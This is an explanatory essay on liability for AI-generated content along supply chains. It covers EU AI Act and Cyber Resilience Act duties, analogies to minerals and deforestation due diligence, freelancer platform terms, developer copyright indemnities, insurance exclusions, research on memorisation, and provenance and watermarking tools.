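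An agency's claim to documentation from a model's developer can depend on how it sends its requests. Suppose an agency writes a short program that sends requests to an image model and saves the results in its own picture library. Since the Act treats a firm that puts a system into service for its own use as a provider, the agency could argue that the developer owes it documentation. If its staff typed the same requests into the developer's website, they would have no such claim, even though they would get the same pictures.

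The reason for the difference, according to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, is that firms need to understand a model to integrate it and to meet their obligations "under this or other regulations". A freelancer has few obligations under the AI Act, but she must still comply with copyright law, so the reason would apply to her as well. However, a recital only helps to interpret the Act and gives her no rights.

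She can read the summary of training content that every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish. Anything beyond that depends on what the developer chooses to tell her.

### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the duty to document general-purpose models. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

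| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, including documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and rules on telling people about AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generators that were already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
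| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

An integrator can already ask a model's developer for documentation and complain if it gets none. The written agreements with suppliers will matter only when the high-risk rules start to apply. The maker of a medication app that counts as a medical device has until August 2028 to comply with those rules, although from December 2026 the Product Liability Directive makes it liable for injuries.

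### Checking components for security

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, also requires integrators to check the components of their products. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over components from other firms so that they do not compromise the security of the finished product. The duty covers free and open-source components too. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer might check whether a component receives regular security updates, look for it in databases of known vulnerabilities, or test it. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability must tell whoever maintains the component and deal with the problem in its own product.

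The manufacturer also has to draw up a "software bill of materials", a list of at least the main components. Such a list for Cursor's Composer 2, if it covered models, would have named Kimi K2.5 on launch day. Customers might still not have seen it, because manufacturers do not have to publish the list.

The law has required manufacturers to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The duty to check components follows in December 2027.

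The checks concern security, so they may catch a component that leaks patients' data but not one that copies a cartoon character or invents a dose. The law excludes medical devices because they have their own security rules. It is also unclear whether a model that stays on its developer's servers counts as a component of the product that uses it.

### What minerals and cattle suggest

Governments have already tried to make companies trace materials through long supply chains. Three of these laws put the main work in different places.

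The EU's conflict minerals regulation aims to stop trade in tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from financing armed groups. Since 2021 it has applied to firms that import these minerals and metals into the EU above set quantities. Importers of metal have to identify the smelters and refiners that processed it and obtain independent audit reports on them or other evidence that they act responsibly. Phone shops have no duties under it. The checks concentrate on smelters because they mix ore from many mines, after which it is usually impractical to tell where the metal came from.

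Training a model does much the same to drawings and books as smelting does to ore, and only a few organisations train leading models. The comparison suggests auditing the developer while it still has its records, and letting everyone after it rely on the audit. A freelancer would then need to know only whether her image generator's developer had passed. But a smelter buys its ore and should have invoices, whereas many training datasets have no such records. An audit could show clients which developers keep proper records, and might encourage others to start, but it could not recreate missing records for existing models.

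The EU's deforestation regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. The firm that first puts a product on the EU market has to collect the location of the land it came from, assess the risk of deforestation and file a statement in an EU database, which issues a reference number. Under the original 2023 text, the number would follow the product through the chain, so a later trader could cite the first firm's statement instead of repeating the investigation. Since an amendment in December 2025, firms later in the chain no longer have to file statements of their own, and only the first of them has to collect and keep the number. None of this had started to apply by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well the numbers work.

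A developer could similarly file one statement about a model and give its customers a reference number for it. The freelancer would put the number on her invoice, which would take almost no effort, and the agency would keep the number. A rights holder with a complaint would then know which model to ask about.

The number would be weaker evidence than it is for coffee. An inspector can compare a farm's stated location with satellite images, but nobody outside the developer can check its claim to have licensed its training pictures without access to the data. Even an honest statement describes the model, not the output, so a developer that licensed every picture may still supply a mascot that resembles one of them.

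The United States put the duty near the end of the chain instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires companies that file reports with it to inquire whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. If it may have, they generally have to investigate further. An electronics company may be many steps away from the mine, much as an agency is many steps away from the pictures in a training dataset.

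The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates in *Conflict Minerals* that 63% of the companies that filed in 2023 reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Of those that investigated further, an estimated 62% said they could not determine the source.

The preliminary inquiries improved quickly at first, then more slowly. Figures from GAO for 2014 to 2020 imply that about 30% of companies reached a conclusion in the first year and 49% in the second, but the share had risen to only 58% by 2020. It fell to 51% in 2022, and GAO found no significant change since 2015. The conclusions can also be vague. The most common one in 2020 was that the minerals might have come from one of the countries concerned.

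The companies may have had little reason to try harder, since the SEC does not fully enforce the rule. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) notes that companies must still try in good faith to find the country of origin, but that enforcement relief remains in place for some of the due diligence provisions. The figures therefore reflect a weakly enforced duty, and a stricter one might achieve more. Smuggling also obscures the origin of minerals, especially gold, whatever the companies do.

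Even so, the American experience suggests that agencies would struggle to trace training data if they were required to. Large listed companies often cannot find out where their gold came from, and a design agency with six staff is even less likely to find out where an image model's training pictures came from. It would write to the developer, receive a standard reply and record that it could not determine the source.

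### Paperwork and the smallest firms

Critics of due diligence laws say companies learn to fill in forms without changing what they do. In a June letter to President Trump, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quoted one such critic, who argued that the American filings contain too little supply chain information for the law to work as intended, and blamed the law itself, the SEC's rules and the companies. Other findings are more mixed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven't Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says* reports that, according to GAO, the rule has encouraged companies to track their minerals better and raised international awareness, but has not brought peace.

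The comparison is a little unfair to AI rules, because ending a war through companies' annual reports is a much larger aim than getting a developer to tell an integrator that its model often confuses milligrams and micrograms. The integrator can act on that information the same day. Due diligence seems most useful when it gives a specific fact to someone who can act on it, which a statement that an agency "takes AI risks seriously" does not do.

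The burden on small firms is a more serious objection. A large developer can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, but a freelancer has to do the work herself. If a client's questionnaire about a €400 mascot takes her three hours, and she values her time at €40 an hour, answering it costs her 30% of the fee.

The OECD says how much due diligence a firm does should depend on its size, its involvement in the harm and how severe the harm is. It encourages small firms to share the work through industry groups, and larger firms to help them. But exempting small firms from a law does not necessarily protect them from its effects. If an agency's client has to check its suppliers, it will send the agency a questionnaire, and the agency may forward it to the freelancer. The freelancer would have no legal duty to answer but might lose the job if she did not.

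Limiting what each firm has to pass on would reduce that problem. The developer would document the model once for everyone, the integrator would test its own product, and the freelancer would say which tool she had used and what she had asked for. She already knows those things, so she could send them in an email. Such a disclosure might also have alerted King Features to the use of AI in its reading list, and Deloitte's client to the use of AI that led to the false citations.

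## The view that contracts and insurance should settle it

Supporters of this view think lawmakers should let freelancers and agencies agree, before work starts, on who pays if AI output turns out to be a copy. If a freelancer makes a mascot with an image generator, telling the agency which generator she used does not settle that question.

The argument relies on buyers and sellers knowing their own risks. A poster for a school play and a mascot for a national cereal brand could both copy a protected drawing, but the mistake would cost far more on the cereal box. A legislator has to write one rule for both, but an agency can sell the school a cheap picture with no promises and charge the cereal maker more for one that a lawyer has checked, with a promise to pay if the check missed something.

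Contracts also change faster than laws. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists 23 dated sets of changes to the company's product terms in the year to mid-November 2026. During the same year, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

Insurance turns a rare large loss into a regular small one. If one AI-made mascot in a thousand led to a €40,000 claim, the average cost would be €40 a mascot, a tenth of the freelancer's €400 fee, and she could add it to her price. Nobody knows the real frequency yet, but an insurer with records from thousands of designers could estimate it better than a parliament.

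The mascot's owner has not signed any of these contracts, so they cannot take away her claim. They determine who bears the loss once she makes the claim.

### What sellers promise

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true. Clients often ask for a warranty that the work is original and infringes nobody's rights. If that proves false, a freelancer who checked everything, and who would owe nothing under fault liability, can still owe her client the full loss because she promised a result. Adding "to the best of my knowledge" brings the promise closer to fault liability, so a client's lawyer has good reason to remove the phrase.

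American law adds a similar warranty to some sales even if nobody writes it down. Section 2-312 of the Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that the states have adopted with variations. Under Minnesota's version, a seller who regularly deals in goods of the kind sold warrants that they are free of any rightful claim of infringement, unless the parties agree otherwise. The warranty applies regardless of what the seller knew. But a buyer who supplies specifications must protect the seller against claims that arise from following them, so a shop that ordered mugs with "a mouse like Mickey" would have to protect the mug maker.

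The rule is much less useful for design work. American courts usually look at the main purpose of a mixed contract, and a client who commissions a mascot is mostly buying a service rather than goods such as a mug. A freelancer who emails a picture file has therefore probably not given the statutory warranty. Her client has to rely on the contract, which on small jobs is often the one the freelance platform supplies.

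### Fiverr and Upwork

Fiverr, a marketplace where freelancers sell fixed services, allows AI in every category. Its *Community Standards* require freelancers to make sure they have all necessary rights in what they create, including copyright and trademarks. If AI-assisted work turns out to infringe, Fiverr removes it and may permanently suspend the freelancer's account. In its AI guidelines, Fiverr calls freelancers "fully accountable for the final work they deliver".

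A freelancer can tell whether she has customised the picture for the client, but not whether she holds all the rights in it.

Fiverr does not require her to volunteer that she used AI. Clients who object must tell her before or at the start of the order, and she must then comply. If she deceives the client about how she did the work, Fiverr may cancel the order, refund the client in full and suspend her permanently. The refund would be €400 in the mascot case, or 1% of the owner's claim.

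Upwork, a rival marketplace, asks for more openness. A copy of an Upwork help article tells freelancers to always disclose AI use to clients and to make sure that their content is original and follows the AI tool's terms. Terms.Law's *Upwork's Terms* (2023) explains that hiring someone on Upwork automatically creates a contract between client and freelancer, on optional terms that the platform provides. Those terms transfer the work to the client on payment, but they cannot transfer a copyright that never existed, so the buyer of a purely AI-made logo may still get no exclusive rights.

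The platforms don't make these promises themselves. In an Upwork contract reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CLIENT ACKNOWLEDGEMENTS Clause in Contracts*, the client accepts that Upwork makes no representations about the quality, security or legality of freelancers' work. According to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of online terms, Upwork's users also promise to cover claims over the platform's own use of their work, including infringement claims. A freelancer could therefore owe money to both her client and the platform over the same mascot.

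### What developers promise their customers

The largest developers now promise to defend some customers against copyright claims over AI output. These indemnities are the best evidence for the contractual view, because no law required them. They also partly offset the terms under which business customers protect OpenAI, since some of those customers now get protection in return.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, contain its indemnity, and Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is in its product terms. Google's clause appears in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and Google Cloud lists the services it covers. Adobe (2024) covers output from Firefly, its family of generative models. Anthropic introduced an indemnity for commercial customers at the start of 2024, and its 2025 terms had exclusions much like OpenAI's. The anonymous comparison site stateofai.pages.dev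 reports that the AI companies it compares exempt indemnities from their usual limits on liability, but it is a weak source for anyone about to sign a contract.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Whom it protects | What can end the protection | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers of its programming interface (API) and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | The customer | Editing the output; not using the filters; trademark claims; output the customer should have known was infringing | None in the May 2025 business agreement |
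| Microsoft | Customers of paid Copilots and of services such as Azure OpenAI | The customer | Disabling the filters; trademark claims; use the customer should have known was likely to infringe; missing safeguards on configurable products | None in the commitment itself |
| Google | Customers who pay for a listed service, such as Gemini in Workspace | The customer | Ignoring Google's tools for responsible use; trademark claims; use after the rights holder complains | Reportedly none |
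| Adobe | Customers whose contract includes the Firefly indemnity, for listed features | The customer and its affiliates | Uploading an image that infringes by itself; use after Adobe says to stop | Depends on the main contract |
| Anthropic | Commercial customers, for paid use | The customer | Editing the output; knowing infringement; trademark claims | Reportedly none |

The indemnities mostly do not cover freelancers. OpenAI's output indemnity does not mention ChatGPT Business (its plan for smaller teams) or individual subscriptions. Google excludes free use and use paid for with credits. Adobe's 2024 guidance for large customers described the Firefly indemnity as an extra that some of them could buy.

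How an agency accesses a model can matter as much as the price it pays. An agency that sends prompts to OpenAI through the API qualifies for the indemnity, but apparently not if its staff type the same prompts into ChatGPT Business. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its rules on who can demand a model's documentation.

None of these developers promises to protect the customer's own clients. In its May 2025 business agreement, which a newer version replaced in January 2026, OpenAI promised to hold the "Customer" harmless. If the mascot's owner sued the agency for selling the picture, OpenAI would have to defend the agency, provided it met the conditions. If she sued the agency's client for printing the picture on packaging, the client would have no claim against OpenAI. The client would seek reimbursement from the agency, which would have to argue that this demand counts as a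 third-party infringement claim. The wording allows that argument but does not settle it.

Whoever provides the indemnity also runs the case. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI controlled the defence and any settlement, and the customer had to notify it promptly and cooperate. An agency that paid the owner without telling OpenAI, to keep its client happy, would probably recover nothing from OpenAI afterwards.

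### What voids the promise

OpenAI's indemnity does not cover output that someone has modified or used in combination with other companies' products. Adobe (2025) likewise limits the indemnity for its Experience Cloud marketing tools to "unmodified" output. But Fiverr tells freelancers to refine AI output meaningfully, and only a person's own changes can create a copyright in the result. A designer who redraws the mascot's ears and replaces its colours makes it more valuable to the client but loses the developer's protection. A strict reading of OpenAI's clause might also exclude an untouched picture that she placed in a layout made with another company's software.

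Microsoft is more generous here, because customers may edit the output as long as they do not modify, use or distribute it in a way they should know is likely to infringe. The phrase "should know" brings fault liability back into the contract, so the indemnity is more useful when the output resembles an obscure small-press character that no careful designer would have recognised than when it resembles a famous one such as Ultraman.

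Trademark claims are the largest gap in coverage for logos and mascots. A trademark protects signs that tell customers who made a product, which is what a mascot does. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a customer who uses Copilot to make an original-looking logo that happens to resemble an existing trademark, and concludes that Microsoft's commitment would not cover it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also exclude trademark claims. A rights holder with both a copyright and a trademark will usually claim under both, so even a customer who qualifies for coverage may have to pay for the trademark part of the lawsuit.

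OpenAI also excludes its Prompt-to-Voice feature from the indemnity entirely and requires customers to get express consent before reproducing anyone's voice. A customer in the position of the Berlin video maker would have had to pay Manfred Lehmann without OpenAI's help.

Integrators have to keep evidence. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires a customer that builds its own service on Azure OpenAI to:

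- include an instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright,
- test the service for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep the report,
- switch on specified filters if the service writes text or code.

A customer making a claim has to show that it did all this. Microsoft usually gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing service. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, notes that the rule applies to any configurable product, even if the customer never changes the settings. Microsoft lists the safeguards on a separate page, which it can revise without altering its product terms. A large company can have its legal department watch that page, but a three-person integrator has to notice changes itself.

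The tests are still a good use of a contract. An integrator that runs them is more likely to catch a copy before a client sees it, and Microsoft can change the list as it learns which safeguards work.

### Who promises to pay for injuries

The copyright indemnities do not cover injuries, and some contracts make the integrator protect the developer. Microsoft warns customers that it did not design its online services for uses where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Customers who use them that way anyway must cover Microsoft's losses from any resulting claim, even one alleging that Microsoft was negligent in designing the service. No limit elsewhere in the contract reduces what they owe. The maker of the medication app could therefore pay for a defect in a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

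Under OpenAI's terms, its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and customers who use them in healthcare are responsible for complying with the law. Its 2025 agreement required customers to cover claims related to the applications they built.

These clauses affect only what the two companies can recover from each other, not the patient's own claim. Supporters of the contractual view would say that the integrator accepted the risk and could have charged for it. But the developer knows far more about how often its model confuses doses, so the integrator may not have known how much to charge.

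### Disclosure between agencies and advertisers

Trade bodies have concentrated on getting agencies and advertisers to tell each other when they use AI. In 2023 two British bodies, the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, which represents agencies, and ISBA, which represents advertisers, published twelve joint principles on generative AI. Under these, agencies and advertisers should be open with each other about AI, and neither should include AI-generated content in material for the other without agreement. They should also check the tools they use and keep people responsible for the results.

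Asking for the client's agreement first is a sensible rule because it lets the client refuse or bargain over the risk. It would have covered the AI-made citations in Deloitte's report to the Australian government. But an agency can follow the rule only if its freelancers say what they used. An agency that hires through Fiverr has to ask at the start, since the platform does not require sellers to disclose AI use.

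The principles do not determine who pays for a claim. An agency and a client that wanted to share the risk could do so in a few lines of their contract. The agency would name its tools, the client would approve them, and the agency would pay if it used any others or skipped an agreed check. They could cap the agency's liability for other losses at the amount it can insure. These terms would match what each side knows more closely than an unlimited warranty does.

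### What insurers will cover

A general liability policy is the basic insurance that most American businesses buy. It covers injuries, damage to property and some harms from the business's own advertising, including certain copyright claims. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harm arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes only the advertising cover, and another applies to policies that cover finished products and work.

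Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so a business may still have cover in 2026 and lose it at renewal. The broadest exclusion poses the greatest risk to the integrator with the medication app, because it could remove cover for the patient's injury.

The new exclusions take less cover from advertising agencies than they might expect, because the standard general liability policy already excludes most advertising harms caused by businesses whose trade is advertising, publishing or designing websites for others. It also excludes advertising harms for which a business is liable only because it promised in a contract to pay. The client in the mascot case makes cereal, so the exclusion for advertising businesses does not apply to it, but the new exclusions could take its cover away. Even without them, the client might have to argue that a mascot on packaging counts as an advertisement.

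Agencies buy professional liability insurance to cover mistakes in their work, but insurers are reconsidering that coverage too. In 2025 W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, that would remove coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. An agency must also describe its work accurately when it applies. If it says it does not use AI because none of its freelancers has mentioned using it, the insurer may contest a later claim.

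Other insurers sell cover for AI. Since 2025, some at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy through the Canadian company Armilla, which first assesses the AI system. The policy can pay for losses if the system later performs worse than expected. This suits a chatbot that answers thousands of questions, because its errors are easy to count. It is harder to measure how likely an image model is to copy a little-known character.

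### Following the €40,000

Suppose the agency's contract with its client promises that the mascot infringes nothing and that the agency will cover any intellectual property claim without limit. The agency hired the freelancer through Fiverr. She generated the mascot with an individual ChatGPT subscription and redrew the ears. The agency's professional liability policy has no AI exclusion and a €5,000 deductible per claim.

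The owner writes to the client, whose name is on the packaging, and the client passes the letter to the agency. Suppose everyone accepts that the owner is entitled to the full €40,000. The agency's insurer pays €35,000. The agency pays the remaining €5,000 out of the €7,600 it had left after paying the freelancer, and the client pays nothing.

The insurer can then generally take over the agency's rights against whoever caused the loss. The freelancer promised that she had all the necessary rights, so the insurer could ask her for €35,000 and the agency could ask for its €5,000. Her subscription does not include an indemnity, so she would have to pay these claims herself, and in practice the insurer is unlikely to recover much of its money.

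If the policy had an AI exclusion, the agency would owe the whole €40,000, five times what it charged the client. It could try to recover that money only from a freelancer who earned €400.

The agency would have been better off giving the freelancer an account on its own ChatGPT Enterprise plan. It would then be OpenAI's customer for the mascot and could ask OpenAI to defend it against a copyright claim, provided nobody had edited the picture. It would still lose that protection if someone redrew the ears, and might lose it if the claim was for trademark infringement. The argument about reimbursement would also remain open because the owner wrote to the client first, so the agency would still need its insurance.

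### Promises that small sellers cannot keep

The freelancer in this example signed a promise that she could not check and could not afford to honour. That is the main objection to leaving the matter to contracts. The case for contracts assumed that the parties know their own risks, but neither she nor the agency does. Because nobody can verify her promise, the client learns from it only that she was willing to sign, not how safe the mascot is.

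Bargaining power may explain the terms better than knowledge does. SAMexpert reports that since August 2026 Microsoft's standard terms have provided everything its consultants leave behind, such as code and AI agents, "AS-IS, WITHOUT ANY WARRANTY", even when the customer paid for it. Microsoft still promises that its consultants will work professionally, and customers can negotiate different terms. But Microsoft, which sells its own AI models and employs many lawyers, does not promise results by default, while a freelancer on Fiverr does.

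Supporters can reply that the problem lies in particular contracts and that better standard terms would fix it. A freelancer could promise only what she knows: which tool she used, what she asked for, which images she uploaded and what searches she ran. She would pay the full loss if any of those statements were false. For copying she could not have found, the terms could limit her liability to her fee or to whatever her insurance pays. The client would lose a promise worth very little and gain facts that help it decide whether to buy.

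Pooled insurance could cover much of the rest. If a platform had 100,000 AI-assisted design orders a year and 20 successful claims of €40,000 each, the claims would cost €800,000, or €8 an order, before the insurer's expenses and profit. That is 2% of a €400 fee, which a buyer would hardly notice. The platform already processes the payments and could collect the premium with them, and the insurer could learn from the platform's records which tools and kinds of work lead to claims.

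Insurers have reason to hesitate, because many AI claims could arrive at once. If a popular image model had memorised a character, thousands of designers might sell copies of it in the same month. A fire insurer limits a similar risk by not insuring every house on one street, but an insurer would struggle to spread its risk across designers because most of them use the same few models. A pool might therefore need a limit on total payments or help from the developers, who already indemnify some of their larger customers.

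Fiverr and Upwork are the obvious places to try this, since they write the terms for huge numbers of small jobs and could change them without new legislation. So far, their terms leave responsibility for infringement with the freelancer.

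## What an intermediary can find out about a model and its output

Fiverr's rule that a freelancer must hold all the rights in her work makes sense only if she can find out whether she does. The sealed container defence, by contrast, rests on the idea that a seller should not be liable for a defect she had no way to discover. Some tools that could help the freelancer examine the output, others search the training data for its source, and others record which program made it. She can use the cheapest in minutes, but the ones that could settle a dispute over copying mostly need data that only the developer has.

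### How often ordinary requests produce copies

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often AI output is a copy. Much of the research on memorisation instead tests whether a determined person can make a model recite its training data, which Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls extraction. A model has memorised text if it can be made to produce it, and extraction happens when the text comes out. By the usual research standard, a match is good evidence of copying only if it runs to at least 50 tokens (word fragments), or about 37 words. Anything much shorter could be coincidence.

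People who set out to extract memorised text from a model can get a lot of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered up to 95.8% of one book from commercial models of 2025, although most of its tests recovered 10% or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception and could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter novel.

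The choice of training data may reduce how often a model reproduces its training text. *Mimir* (2026), a paper on a small model trained on permissible data, describes an audit that gave the model 64 tokens of a training text and checked whether it continued with the next 64 exactly. It did so in 5,562 of 136.6 million tests, or about one in 24,600, and the reviewers classed only one of those matches as expressive prose. Small models also tend to memorise less than large ones, so the low rate may be partly due to the model's size.

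A freelancer who simply asks for a travel article may get text that already exists online, without trying to extract it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday prompts, then searched a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web for matches. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text was in passages of at least 50 characters that already existed online. Many of these were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

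Factual writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, and more than 27% of the text in encyclopedia-style articles matched existing web text. Copying was worse in code than in prose. One chatbot reproduced 1,024 characters of existing code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. A copywriter therefore has less to worry about than someone who writes how-to guides. Telling the Llama models not to copy cut their average overlap from around 16% to around 6%, but some models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

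Those chatbots are now two years old, and Aerni and colleagues could only guess at what was in their training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) instead tested three models whose complete training data is public. They counted how often an output contained at least 50 tokens copied word for word, across four combinations of model and dataset.

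| What the model received | Outputs with a long copy | Prompts that gave at least one long copy in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% | 3.3% to 7.2% |
| A sentence close in subject to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% | 10.7% to 16.2% |
| The opening of a training document (a deliberate attack) | 9.0% to 13.6% | 21.1% to 35.9% |

The last column matters to a freelancer because she rarely sells the first thing a model produces. If she generates ten drafts, she is several times more likely to have a copied passage in at least one of them than if she generates only one. Whether she delivers it depends on which draft she picks, and the draft with the copied passage may well look best because a professional once polished that text.

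Many of the copies would cause no trouble, since the models tended to respond to everyday sentences with Bible passages, reading exercises or repetitive loops. The models had not yet been trained as chatbots, and that training could raise or lower the rates. Still, both studies suggest that ordinary requests for text produce a long copy at most about 3% of the time.

Integrators who fine-tune a model face a higher risk that its output will copy existing text. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on out-of-copyright English and Dutch works. The models hardly ever reproduced the texts before fine-tuning, but afterwards almost every answer was an exact or nearly exact copy of a passage. An integrator has its fine-tuning texts on file, so it can compare the app's answers with them before selling the app. It is much harder to know how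 fine-tuning affects the model's reproduction of the developer's original training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claims that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce most of a memorised book, but Cooper objects that the measure behind this claim counts matches as short as five words.

These figures don't cover images. *Finding DoRI* (2025), a paper on image models, notes that only Stable Diffusion v1.4 (2022) had a comprehensive public list of prompts known to reproduce training images. The mascot's owner may have a claim even if the output doesn't reproduce a training image, because a new drawing of her character in a new pose can still be too similar to the original.

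### Searching for the original

The simplest check is to look for an earlier version of the text or picture. A plagiarism checker cuts a text into short overlapping runs of words and looks each one up in an index of web pages and publications. A reverse image search turns a picture into a list of numbers that describes its shapes and colours, then finds the pictures in its index with the most similar lists.

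When a plagiarism checker or an image search finds a match, the seller can see the original and judge whether the two are too close. She learns much less when it finds nothing, because these tools cannot find a drawing from a small-press comic that nobody has put online, or a book that the checker has not indexed. A plagiarism checker may also miss a close paraphrase, and an image search may miss the same character in a different pose.

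It is hard to say how often these searches miss a copy. Measuring that would take a large collection of AI pictures that people had already matched to the originals, and *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) names the lack of one as an obstacle to progress. Running an image search is sensible for a freelancer, but nobody can tell her how much it reduces her risk.

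Similarity scoring compares two pictures. A program trained to recognise copies turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the score measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. *Finding DoRI* uses the program SSCD and counts a picture that scores above 0.7 as a replica. That threshold is a research convention, and a court that asks whether an ordinary person would confuse two characters might draw the line elsewhere.

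Scoring compares two pictures, so a seller cannot use it to find an original they do not already suspect. It suits an integrator better than a freelancer. A website that generates pictures could score every output against a library of a few thousand famous characters, which would catch Ultraman even if the user typed "Tiga". The website would still miss the small-press character because nobody would have thought to add it to the library.

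Filters for code work more like plagiarism checkers. As the AI programming tool writes, the filter looks up each stretch of code in an index of public repositories, where programmers share their work. It then blocks a match or shows the programmer its source and licence. A freelancer usually has to switch the filter on only once.

The filters can flag harmless code, because there are only so many ways to do something like start a web server. They can also miss copied code once someone has changed the names in it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that each new name breaks a long exact match into short fragments that many programs share, so the true source drops down the list of search results. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, exact matching scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how near the top the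 true source appeared.

### Tracing an output to the training data

A web search covers what is public today, which may be quite different from what the developer used. It would be better to search the training data itself. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. Barmina and colleagues rebuilt the method for their own tests, and it works like this:

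1. Find every run of words in the output that appears word for word in the training data, and extend each run as far as it will go.
2. Keep the runs made of the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens of output.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each run.
4. Join overlapping runs if the longer passage also appears in the data.

The search is fast because the tool first builds an index, a sorted list of every position in the data, then looks up phrases in it the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Barmina and colleagues tested their version on 360 passages from the training data. It found the exact text every time and the source document in 357 cases. The other three passages each appeared in more than ten documents.

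When the tool reports a match, the passage is in the training data, which an American copyright owner may struggle to prove. A search could also clear a freelancer whose mascot's slogan was never in the data. But the tool matches only words in the same order, so it would not find a paraphrase.

Few intermediaries can use it, because it works only if the developer has published all of the training data. Most downloadable models do not meet that condition, and neither do ChatGPT and Midjourney. Indexing the data also takes a lot of computing time. The largest of the three datasets, with about six trillion tokens, took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time, or around six weeks on a 64-core server. A developer could index its data once and then answer customers' questions without publishing anything, but the freelancer cannot do this herself.

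Statistical attribution tries to answer a broader question, namely which training examples made the model produce a particular output, even if no words or pixels match. In principle, a researcher could remove one drawing from the training data, train the model again and see how much less likely the mascot had become. The difference is that drawing's influence:

influence of a drawing = likelihood of the mascot with the drawing in the data − likelihood without it

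Nobody can retrain a large model once for each of a billion pictures, so researchers estimate each picture's influence from how strongly it changes the model's parameters during training. This requires access to both the model and its training data, which most intermediaries don't have. The estimate can also be hard to interpret. A generated picture of a mouse probably owes a little to thousands of mouse drawings, and a small influence from one of them does not make it a copy. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) compares AI systems to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because nobody can easily take the finished system apart and see what each supplier contributed.

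### Signed records and watermarks

Other tools record where an output came from as a program makes it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. When a program that follows the standard saves a picture, it attaches a record of which program made it, when, and what edits followed. It also calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with a suitable viewer can then check the signature and whether the file still matches the fingerprint.

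An agency could learn from such a record that its freelancer had used an image generator, even if she had not mentioned it. But a screenshot does not preserve the record, and many websites and editing programs remove it. A picture without a record may therefore be a photograph, an old drawing or an AI picture saved in the wrong format. Pasted text generally carries no record, so the standard would not have helped King Features with its list of invented books.

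A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the output. In a picture, the generator changes the pixels very slightly in a pattern that a detector can recognise. In text, it can favour certain words. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model leans towards the favoured half. A person who does not know the key would choose favoured words about half the time. The detector counts the favoured words, *g*, among the total, *T*, and works out how surprising the count is:

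z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. In a 20-word slogan, the same proportion is 13 words and z is only 1.3. Ordinary writing would reach that count about one time in eight, so short texts are hard to identify. Rewriting a long text gradually replaces the favoured words, so a freelancer who follows Fiverr's advice to refine AI output makes the watermark weaker.

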